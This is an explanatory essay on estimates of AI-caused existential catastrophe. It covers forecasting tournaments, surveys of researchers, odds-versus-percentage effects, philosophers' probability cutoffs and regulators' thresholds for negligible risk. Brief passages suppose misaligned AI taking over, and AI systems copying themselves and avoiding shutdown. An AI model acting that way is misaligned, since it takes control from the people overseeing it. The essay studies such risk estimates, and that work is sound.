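
### The sceptics' 0.12%

In April and May 2023, the institute ran an eight-week project to find out why the two sides had moved so little. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that 11 of the 22 participants were sceptical about AI risk and 11 were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other people in effective altruism.

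The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the population stays below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The sceptics' number is so low partly because of the definition. As a check, the researchers also asked about the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic answered 1%, about eight times the figure for existential catastrophe. The definition also excludes a future in which AI takes permanent control of the world but many people stay alive and the economy grows. So the sceptics' 0.12% doesn't cover every way AI could ruin humanity's future.

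The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. But the sceptics expected AI to take much longer to far surpass humans at everything, and they thought that killing every human would remain difficult even for a very capable system. They also expected AI to develop dangerous goals less often, and society to respond better. They based these views on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group reasoned from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

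The disagreement was largely about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics put the chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. Much of the risk the sceptics saw therefore lay beyond the 2100 deadline.

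Many of the sceptics thought their own numbers were worryingly high. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### Estimates from individuals and surveys of researchers

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe between 2021 and 2120. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill used 1 in 1,000 for the coming century in their argument that the far future should guide our choices. They assumed a conservative figure so that readers who doubted the danger could still follow the argument. It therefore shouldn't count as independent support for the sceptics' similar estimate of 0.12%.

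An expert in the tournament based a forecast on Ord's book, and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the exchange in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours.

The same objection applies to very low numbers that come without a method. Writers usually credit Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and a prominent sceptic, with an estimate below 0.01% and with the remark that an asteroid is more likely to wipe us out. Taken literally, the remark implies a number far lower than 0.01%, since such an impact has at most a 1 in a million chance per century. Both are better read as ways of saying that the danger isn't worth worrying about. The same goes for "zero". No evidence could ever raise a probability of zero, because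 multiplying zero by anything gives zero, and few people who say "zero" would accept that.

Surveys of AI researchers give higher figures. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them, and half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", at 5% or more. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism of how AI Impacts framed the question. Other critics object that people who build AI systems have no special knowledge of whether those systems will end civilisation. The question also covers a loss of control that people could survive, which the institute's definitions exclude.

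Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers and answers its title question with "our survey suggests not". This need not contradict the AI Impacts survey, since a researcher may give extinction a 5% chance and still be more concerned about something else. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

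The table puts the main estimates in order, leaving out the answers that the public gave as odds.

| Who | Year | Event caused by AI | Deadline | Estimate | As odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Over 10% of people die | 2030 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Experts, if progress is slow | 2026 | Over 10% of people die | 2030 | 0.08% | 1 in 1,250 |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 2021 | Catastrophe at least as bad as extinction | A century | 0.1%, assumed | 1 in 1,000 |
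| Sceptics | 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 0.12% | 1 in 830 |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 1 in 260 |
| Experts, if progress is slow | 2026 | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | 2% | 1 in 50 |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | 2.13% | 1 in 47 |
| AI experts | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% | 1 in 33 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 5% | 1 in 20 |
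| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 2026 | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| Concerned group | 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 20% | 1 in 5 |

### One in 30 million

Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through an online platform for research participants. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

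The institute then asked the same group the question in a different format. Participants first saw ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of each catastrophe. The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI figure is 600,000 times lower than the 2% from the first survey.

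The researchers replaced percentages with odds and added the examples at the same time, so either change might have caused the drop. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested ways to separate the two effects, such as giving the rare examples as percentages, or keeping the odds but using only common events, like a die landing on five.

Asking for odds instead of a percentage may itself lower people's estimates. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see a 5% chance as less risky than 1 in 20, although the two are equal. If "1 in 1,000" sounds more alarming than "0.1%", someone who wants to say that extinction is very unlikely will have to give a smaller probability when answering in odds. But this research is about how people react to numbers they read, and the effect alone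 is unlikely to change an answer by a factor of 600,000.

The examples shown to participants probably also affect how low their estimates go. In a later test, the institute removed the rarest examples, and several participants chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger suggests that they may have had little idea how small the probability was, or they may have been trying to tell the researchers that they thought it was very low.

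The figure of 1 in 30 million is therefore poor evidence that AI extinction is that unlikely. Its precision is misleading, because most people have no practice telling one in a million from one in a billion. A different list of examples could well have produced a number a hundred times higher or lower.

But the experiment gives just as much reason to doubt the 2%. People answering in percentages tend to choose whole numbers, and 1 or 2 may be the smallest that come to mind. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, who headed the US Federal Trade Commission. Asked on a New York Times podcast for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, she said that she had to be an optimist. Pressed on whether that meant zero, she replied, in Karger's paraphrase, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%," which is higher than Ord's estimate even though she wanted to play down the risk.

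Examples can also make an estimate more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked his host, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. He told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, and she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The correct figure, he said, was around 1 in 50,000. Karger could tell that the example had helped only because there are records of deaths from stings, and there are no such records for extinction by AI.

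When he gave the interview, the institute had not tried the second version on superforecasters or experts. An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, since many of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic agreed but said a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the superforecasters' answers fell by a factor of only 1,000, their 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000, which could move the estimate from one side of a cutoff to the other.

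### What makes a low estimate credible

A long list of correct predictions would be the best evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, but it is hard to get for small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a hundred unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each a 0.12% chance. The chance that none of the disasters happens is 37% if the first forecaster is right and 89% if the second is. Even if none happened, there would be considerable doubt about which forecaster to believe, and forecasts of human extinction can't be tested a hundred times.

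So far, people who predict the near future well don't give lower estimates of extinction than those who predict it less well. Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about long-term risk. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. As individuals, neither group beat a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue.

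Other good forecasters have reached much higher numbers. Samotsvety, a forecasting team that has done well in public competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want) by 2100 at 25%, provided that no other catastrophe came first. This estimate is for a takeover, which is a different event from extinction.

The choice of who took part may also have skewed the medians. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a major threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. These facts might make the experts' median too high. But Karger points out that the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to spend months forecasting them. He also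 recalls three superforecasters who turned down his invitation because they thought the experts were wrong. If many sceptics stayed away for this reason, the superforecasters' median is too high.

The sceptics' 0.12% meets these standards better than most low estimates. The event and the deadline are exact. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, more than twice as long as the median concerned participant, and the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well. Theoretical arguments did little to persuade the sceptics, but they said they would raise their estimates if tests showed that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. However, the researchers chose these eleven people for their doubts, so their median shows how low a careful sceptic's estimate can be, but not what forecasters in general believe.

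Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates, because both could be wrong in the same direction. He suggests trying each group's number in any decision that depends on it. If 0.3% and 3% lead to the same choice, the disagreement doesn't matter for that decision, but otherwise one should be much less sure which choice is right.

### Forecasts that AI has overtaken

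In 2022, the superforecasters badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Three of the tournament's questions asked about scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and a fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3%, and the experts 8.6%. Across the four questions, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts gave 24.6%.

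Expecting slow progress was one reason for low estimates. According to Karger, participants who were less worried about AI were more confident that its rapid improvement would level off. They also expected people to make AI safe or avoid using dangerous systems. The test results count against the expectation that improvement would level off, but they provide little evidence about how people will handle dangerous systems.

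Superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than they did in the tournament, where their median date for an advanced AI system was 2060, fourteen years later than the experts' date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2047, slightly earlier than the experts did. The definitions of the two systems differ, so the dates don't measure exactly how far the superforecasters moved.

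It is harder to say how much this should raise the older estimates of catastrophe. The sceptics of 2023 already thought that very capable AI was likely by 2100, so their low estimates can't have depended on it never arriving. But they also expected humans to remain in charge for another four centuries, and faster progress makes that less plausible. In the 2026 panel, the experts' median estimate of the risk was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, for both 2050 and 2100. If the sceptics' estimate rose by the same factor, it would go from 0.12% to 0.6%, or about 1 in 170.

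## Which cutoffs do those estimates fall below?

The groups of experts and superforecasters all gave median estimates of at least 1 in 1,000 for AI catastrophe this century, which is above Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000 and every lower cutoff. Some of these medians fall below the highest cutoffs, which Nicolaus Bernoulli, Jacob Bernoulli and d'Alembert suggested for bets and court cases. Estimates below 1 in 1,000 cover only a few years, come from individuals, or come from the survey that asked the public for odds.

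In the table, "above" means the estimate is higher than the cutoff, so the cutoff gives no reason to ignore the risk. "Below" means someone who adopts the cutoff would treat the risk as zero.

| Estimate | As odds | N. Bernoulli: 1 in 32 | Jacob Bernoulli: 1 in 100 | Jacob Bernoulli: 1 in 1,000 | Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | D. Bernoulli: 1 in 100,000 | Borel, human scale: 1 in 10⁶ | Tarsney: 1 in 10⁹ |
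|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, asked for odds: extinction by 2100 | 1 in 30 million | below | below | below | below | below | below | above |
| David Thorstad: existential catastrophe by 2070 | 1 in 5 million | below | below | below | below | below | below | above |
| Superforecasters: extinction by 2030 | 1 in 1 million | below | below | below | below | below | equal | above |
| Superforecasters: over 10% die by 2030 | 1 in 10,000 | below | below | below | equal | above | above | above |
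| Experts, slow progress: over 10% die by 2030 | 1 in 1,250 | below | below | below | above | above | above | above |
| Greaves and MacAskill: a century, assumed | 1 in 1,000 | below | below | equal | above | above | above | above |
| Sceptics: extinction or collapse by 2100 | 1 in 830 | below | below | above | above | above | above | above |
| Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | 1 in 260 | below | below | above | above | above | above | above |
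| Experts, slow progress: over 10% die by 2100 | 1 in 50 | below | above | above | above | above | above | above |
| AI experts: extinction by 2100 | 1 in 33 | below | above | above | above | above | above | above |
| AI researchers: extinction or disempowerment | 1 in 20 | above | above | above | above | above | above | above |
| Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | 1 in 10 | above | above | above | above | above | above | above |
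| Experts, rapid progress: over 10% die by 2100 | 1 in 10 | above | above | above | above | above | above | above |
| Concerned group: extinction or collapse by 2100 | 1 in 5 | above | above | above | above | above | above | above |

Replacing 1 in 100 with D'Alembert's 1 in 128 doesn't change which estimates fall below the cutoff, nor does replacing 1 in 100,000 with Condorcet's 1 in 144,768. Every estimate in the table is far above Monton's 1 in 2 quadrillion and Borel's cutoffs for the Earth and the cosmos.

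When an estimate equals a cutoff, whether it is ignored depends on the cutoff's exact wording. Buffon would have ignored the superforecasters' estimate of 1 in 10,000, because he rounded down probabilities equal to his cutoff as well as those below it. Their estimate of 1 in a million would still count under the effective altruism proposal.

That last estimate covers only the period up to 2030. The same superforecasters gave a 0.03% probability of extinction by 2050, and their estimate for extinction by 2100 is 3,800 times their estimate for extinction by 2030.

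Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts many claims about existential risk, made his estimate in a review of Joseph Carlsmith's report on AI systems that seek power. A commenter on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* laughed at it and told the reviewers to practise calibration. But at least a tenth of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave even lower estimates for extinction by 2100. Excluding a few answers of zero, their highest estimate was about 100 billion times their lowest, so the lowest can't have been much above 1 in 100 billion. That is below Tarsney's cutoff but above Monton's. Some trained forecasters therefore agree with sceptics that the risk is below one in a million, but they are a minority even among superforecasters.

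If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimate for 2100 to 1 in 260,000, the estimate would fall below Buffon's, Daniel Bernoulli's and Condorcet's cutoffs but stay above one in a million.

The highest cutoffs are implausible for a risk of death. A passenger who applied Nicolaus Bernoulli's cutoff of 1 in 32 to flying would ignore a 3% chance of a crash. Buffon used 1 in 1,000 only for money, and his general cutoff was 1 in 10,000. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is 12 times that general cutoff and 1,200 times a cutoff of one in a million. Kosonen concludes that some existential risks, including AI, have probabilities above any reasonable cutoff.

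*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with those that engineers gave before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, likewise finds that the Pascal's mugging objection hardly applies to AI, because the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". It also considers the complaint that estimates for AI lack objective evidence. The *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and people often have to decide using experts' rough judgements. That is a good reason to use the estimates, but they are still imprecise, and a difference as small as that between 1 in 33 and 1 in 32 isn't meaningful.

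### Per century, per year or per day

A risk gets smaller when you state it for a shorter period. Let P be the chance of a catastrophe over T years. If the danger is the same every year, the chance in any one year is

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

This holds because surviving T years means surviving each of them, so (1 − p)^T must equal 1 − P. The same formula gives a daily chance if T is the number of days. A 0.1% chance per century gives p = 1 − 0.999^(1/100), or about 1 in 100,000 per year. A century has 36,525 days, so the daily chance is about 1 in 36.5 million. The same risk is ten times Buffon's cutoff when measured per century and a tenth of the cutoff when measured per year.

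| Over a century | Over a year | Over a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 36.5 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 9,950 | 1 in 3.6 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 950 | 1 in 347,000 |

Even Ord's 1 in 10 falls below the cutoffs of Buffon, Daniel Bernoulli and Condorcet when it is stated as a risk per day. The EA Forum's entry on Pascal's mugging converts a risk of 1 in 100 per century to 1 in 5.2 billion per minute, which is below Tarsney's cutoff as well.

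The formula gives an average yearly risk, but forecasters don't always expect the risk to be constant. The superforecasters' 2.13% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 averages about 1 in 3,600 per year. Their estimate for the years up to 2030 averages about 1 in 80,000 per year, because they expected most of the risk to come later. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel expected a steadier risk if progress is slow. Their estimates of 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 average about 1 in 5,700 and 1 in 3,700 per year. The 0.08% is below 1 in 1,000 mainly because it covers so little time.

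Converting the cutoffs instead of the estimates causes a similar problem. Buffon took 1 in 10,000 from a man's chance of dying within a day. Repeated daily for a year, that becomes about a 3.6% chance of dying, which is large enough to plan for. Borel's one in a million, a risk Parisians accepted from traffic, was also daily. Over a century it also comes to about 3.6%, which is more than the AI experts' 3% estimate for extinction. This doesn't make the risk from AI as acceptable as the risk from traffic, because each Parisian risked only his own life and benefited from going out.

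The right period for measuring a risk depends on the decision. Suppose that crossing a road without looking carries an 8 in a million chance of serious injury, and a pedestrian ignores chances below 1 in 100,000. He can ignore the danger of each crossing. But if he crosses without looking once a day for sixty years, his chance of serious injury is about 16%, and he needs that number to decide whether to make a habit of looking. Similarly, someone who asked every morning whether AI was likely to destroy humanity that day could answer no for a hundred years, and so ignore the risk over the whole century.

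A reasonable rule is to use the period over which the choice could affect the danger, which may be much longer than the time it takes to act. A parliament might pass a law on AI within a year, but the law might then apply for decades. For someone choosing a forty-year career, a constant risk of 0.1% per century comes to about 1 in 2,500, which is above Buffon's cutoff. (How much the law or the career would lower the risk is a separate question.)

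The rule also prevents people from choosing too long a period. Kosonen points out that any argument for ignoring existential risks because they are improbable has to specify a period, since humanity will almost certainly go extinct eventually. The probability of extinction exceeds every cutoff over a long enough period.

The choice of period hardly matters for the lower cutoffs. If the sceptics' 0.12% is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the risk exceeds Buffon's cutoff for any period longer than about six and a half years. It exceeds one in a billion for any period longer than 34 minutes and one in a million for any period longer than 24 days, and few decisions about AI concern a period that short.

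Dividing a catastrophe into narrower scenarios has the same effect as shortening the period. Kosonen imagines listing extinction by asteroid between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055 as one outcome, and extinction during the next hour as another. If you divide the sceptics' 0.12% evenly by month, each month's catastrophe has a probability of about 1 in 780,000. If you then split each month's catastrophe into two equally likely scenarios, one that involves engineered viruses and one that doesn't, every scenario has a probability below one in a million.

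This is a problem for Naive Discounting. Grouping equally good outcomes, which works for the raffle, doesn't help here, because extinction a day later is slightly better or worse than extinction today, and so counts as a different outcome. Every possible extinction could then be negligible even if extinction were nearly certain, which Kosonen calls absurd. She argues that no acceptable way of dividing up outcomes would tell people to ignore a 1 in 10 risk from AI. (Tail Discounting avoids the problem by adding up probabilities from the worst outcome and from the best.)

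### How sure a sceptic has to be

Someone who is convinced that the risk is one in a billion may still have to act as if it were higher, because the reasoning behind that number could be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They observe that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the overall probability is

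P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's estimate. If the catastrophe did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the report.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably too optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Many flawed papers never get retracted. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results it sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*.

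An argument about risk can fail in its background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculations. For example, NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. If each of the three parts has a 99% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the whole argument has a 97% chance of being right.

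Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, and objects that such an estimate is far smaller than the chance that it is wrong. If there is a one in a trillion chance that the physicists' argument fails, and a one in a trillion chance of disaster if it does, the overall risk is at least 10⁻²⁴, about 10¹⁶ times higher than 10⁻⁴⁰. That is still far below Monton's cutoff, so allowing for error doesn't always raise a risk above the cutoff.

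Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for error mostly raises an estimate that is already close to zero, because the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. For a moderate estimate the correction is small, and in their example it changes 10% to 10.001%. They also argue that it is still useful to look for reassurance, because two independent arguments are less likely to both be wrong than one argument is to be wrong.

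A sceptic about AI risk also has to consider that the people with higher estimates might be right. Suppose he gives 1% credence to a view that puts the risk at 5%. Even if he thinks there is no risk on any other view, his overall estimate can't be lower than 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, which is five times Buffon's cutoff. His credence in the 5% view must be under 1 in 500 for his estimate to fall below Buffon's cutoff, under 1 in 50,000 to fall below one in a million, and under 1 in 50 million to fall below Tarsney's cutoff. An overall estimate as low as Thorstad's figure of 1 in 5 million requires a credence of at most 1 in 250,000.

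The sceptic can reply that he finds the higher forecasts uninformative. He may think that people who worry about AI are more likely to join such studies, or that anyone asked for a small percentage tends to say something like 5%. If researchers would have given the same answers whether or not AI was dangerous, their answers are no evidence of danger. If he thinks such answers are ten times as likely when AI will cause a catastrophe as when it won't, he should multiply his own estimate by about ten, from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million. He needn't reserve 1% for a view merely because other people hold it. Under that rule, Pascal's mugger could demand 1% credence in the powers he claims to have, and anyone who followed the rule would have to hand over the wallet.

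He can also question the averaging. An ordinary average, which weights each view's estimate by its credence, makes sense if one of the views must be correct. Some methods of combining opinions use a geometric average, which gives a single high estimate much less influence. With 99% of the weight on one in a billion and 1% on 5%, the geometric average is about 1 in 840 million, while the ordinary average is about 1 in 2,000.

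These replies are enough to reject an automatic 1%, but they don't explain where the sceptic's own number comes from. If he starts at 1 in 100 million, he presumably has an argument for it, and that argument could be flawed. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that it is flawed, and that the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. His overall estimate is then about 1 in 100,000, which is below Buffon's cutoff but ten times one in a million. To ignore the risk under Buffon's cutoff, he must be 99.8% sure that a 5% estimate is wrong, which might be reasonable. A cutoff of one in a million requires him to be 99.998% sure, which is much harder to justify given that superforecasters and experts have so far been about equally accurate and the experts did better on the questions about AI progress.

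## What risks do safety regulators treat as negligible?

Regulators in the US and UK treat a one-in-a-million chance of death as negligible, measured over a single year in the UK and usually over a lifetime in the US. Aviation authorities use one in a billion per hour of flight. Nearly all these limits apply to the risk to one person or to accidents at one site, and nobody designed them for a danger to all of humanity. Physicists have had to judge that kind of danger at least twice, before the first atomic bomb test and before new particle colliders began operating.

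### What counts as a trifle in law

Lawyers call a risk de minimis if it is too small to warrant action, after the maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles". *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) defines a de minimis test as any step in a decision procedure that compares the probability of some outcome with a low number and lets the result affect the decision. An agency might permit every risk below the number and ban every risk above it, or weigh costs and benefits only for the risks above it. It might also leave improbable events out of the analysis, as when engineers design for the "100-year flood", which has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year, and disregard larger floods.

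Only this last kind of test closely resembles the cutoffs of Bernoulli or Monton. A regulator who leaves a risk alone usually means that reducing it isn't worth the cost, not that its probability is zero. Regulators also tend to measure how much one source adds to a person's risk. In Adler's example, Jim has a 1% chance of cancer if he avoids a toxin and a 1.01% chance if he is exposed. His total risk is far above any regulator's cutoff, but the agency looks only at the difference of 1 in 10,000.

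*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson 2020) also distinguishes ignoring a risk from accepting it. A patient may accept a high risk of side effects after weighing it against a medicine's likely benefit, whereas people ignore a de minimis risk without weighing it at all. Many official limits, called tolerability criteria, are about which risks to accept.

Whether an agency may ignore a small risk depends on the statute. Fiksel, in *De Minimis Risk*, complains that US statutes often make absolute demands that nobody can meet, or are too ambiguous to guide regulators. Courts don't always let an agency respond by creating its own exemption. *When the Exemption Becomes the Rule* (Stender, 2018) discusses *Waterkeeper v. EPA*, in which a court held that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not use the de minimis doctrine to excuse farms from reporting air pollution.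 In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled against the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over the dye Orange No. 17. The FDA had put the lifetime cancer risk at 1 in 19 billion, but Congress had banned colour additives that cause cancer in animals, with no exception for small risks.

### One in a million over a lifetime

The American figure comes from food law. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which bans any food additive that causes cancer in animals, whatever the dose. Farmers gave their animals drugs that could cause cancer, and traces remained in the meat. *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels*, an appendix to a National Academies report, describes how the FDA dealt with these residues. In 1973 it proposed to accept a risk of 1 in 100 million, a number that two cancer researchers, Mantel and Bryan, had suggested in 1961. After public comment it changed the number to 1 in a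 million, and by 1979 this way of assessing risks was firmly established. The cutoff rose a hundredfold without any new discovery about what risk is negligible. In a later telephone survey of US agencies that used the 1 in a million figure, none of the officials contacted knew where it came from.

The EPA adopted a range of risk levels instead of a single cutoff after losing a court case in 1987. A lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 may be acceptable for the most exposed person, but the agency tries to bring the risk for as many people as possible down to 1 in a million. It has repeatedly refused to name one level that would apply everywhere. In practice, it almost never regulates a risk below 1 in a million and almost always regulates one above 1 in 10,000.

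Regulation often leaves risks above the 1-in-a-million cutoff. A 1988 review found that 70% of regulated carcinogens still carried a lifetime cancer risk above that level, and 30% carried a risk above 1 in 10,000. The FDA accepted a risk of about 1 in 10,000 from fish contaminated with PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, because the pollution was everywhere and eating fish has benefits.

The limits for workers are looser still. In a 1980 case about benzene, the Supreme Court suggested that a 1 in 1,000 chance of cancer over a working life is significant. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has not set limits that bring the risk from workplace carcinogens below that level, largely because doing so wasn't technically feasible. Its limit for acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics, left workers with an estimated risk of 39 in 1,000. The agency called such risks acceptable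 but never called them insignificant.

### The three bands in the UK

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, sorts risks of death into three bands. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, gives these boundaries for the yearly risk to one person:

- Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits, except in special circumstances.
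- Below 1 in a million, for both groups, it is "broadly acceptable".
- Between these levels it is tolerable, provided that it is as low as reasonably practicable.

HSE defended the lower boundary of 1 in a million per year by comparing it with a person's overall chance of dying, which averages about 1 in 100 per year over a lifetime. One in a million is also roughly the yearly risk of being killed by electricity, which most people accept without much thought. The 1 in 1,000 limit came from earlier work on nuclear power stations, and HSE made the limit for the public ten times stricter because other people impose the risk on them.

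The upper limits have little practical effect, since HSE set them for the activities that are hardest to control and most industries do much better. In 1999/2000 about 1 in 13,000 workers in farming, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) died at work. Most regulation therefore happens in the middle band, where an employer must take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggestion that costs could reach ten times the benefit before becoming grossly disproportionate. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", and COMAH is the set of rules on major industrial accidents.) If a new valve would prevent an expected 0.2 deaths over its working life, the benefit is £330,000, and a company near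 the top of the band might have to pay up to £3.3 million for it.

Even in the lowest band, where HSE wouldn't usually ask for more, an employer must still take any further measure that is reasonably practicable. In the late 1990s the public's yearly risk of dying from gas fires, explosions or carbon monoxide was about 1 in 1.5 million, which is below the boundary. HSE took enforcement action anyway, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and endangering their tenants. HSE also doesn't let anyone shrink a risk by dividing up the time, so a machine that needs a guard must have one however briefly it runs. And HSE believes that society regards some risks as unacceptable, however small the probability, because the consequences are too extreme. That view is nearly the opposite of a philosopher's cutoff, which removes a sufficiently improbable outcome no matter how bad it is.

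These principles remain in force. According to HSE (2025), the 2001 document has moved to the National Archive, and HSE is republishing its framework as web pages but does not intend to change the principles. HSE is also reviewing its guidelines for inspectors on what is reasonably practicable. The same idea of tolerable risk is central to the decisions of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).

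### Reactors and aircraft

The engineer Chauncey Starr was one of the first to propose a numerical limit on the risk from nuclear power. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, quote his recommendation that the risk should not exceed about 1 in 10,000 per person per year, the level people accept in everyday life. Starr thought that engineers should only measure risks, and that in a democracy other people should decide which are acceptable.

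The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose a much lower number in 1986. Its safety goal is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden death that people near a plant already face from other accidents. Adler translates this into 1 in 2 million per year, which implies that other accidents kill about 1 person in 2,000 each year. A second goal applies the same 0.1% limit to deaths from cancer. Because the Commission defined its goals as fractions of existing risks, the added risk it allows would fall if those risks fell.

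In aviation, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, cite a 1988 document from the Federal Aviation Administration that limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. The number comes from a short calculation. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these were due to faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures that could destroy it, and divided by a hundred:

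10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The one-in-a-billion limit therefore applies to each possible failure separately. The limit for all of them together is about a hundred times higher, based on an assumption that there are about a hundred possible failures.

The next table converts these limits to yearly rates, assuming a 70-year lifetime, a 45-year career and an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year.

| Criterion | As stated | Per year, roughly |
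|---|---|---|
| US cancer risk, lower end of the EPA's range | 1 in 1 million per lifetime | 1 in 70 million |
| US nuclear safety goal for accidental death | 1 in 2 million per year | 1 in 2 million |
| UK, broadly acceptable below this | 1 in 1 million per year | 1 in 1 million |
| US cancer risk, upper end of the EPA's range | 1 in 10,000 per lifetime | 1 in 700,000 |
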